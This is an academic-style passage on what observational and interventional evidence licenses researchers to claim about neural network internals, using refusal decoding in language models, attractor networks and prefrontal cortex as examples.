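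Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to specify what a claim about a network's internals commits researchers to. They distinguish what researchers can learn by observing, by intervening, and by asking what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activity whether a language model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal on the tested prompts, but other mechanisms may also contribute. Joshi and colleagues group the hypotheses that a given set of observations and interventions cannot distinguish, and ask researchers to claim only what those hypotheses have in common.

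Whether two attractor networks count as the same also depends on which experiments are possible. The two rank-1 memories are indistinguishable to someone who can only record their normal activity or push it along m. For that person, "the bit lies along m" and "there are two attractors" are both correct, and there is no further fact about single units to report. Silencing unit 1 reveals a difference between the networks, and a description that omits the connections is then incomplete.

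For the prefrontal cortex, a change in the selection vector, a change in the input and an inhibitory latent circuit all remain possible explanations, because researchers have not yet done the interventions that would distinguish between them.
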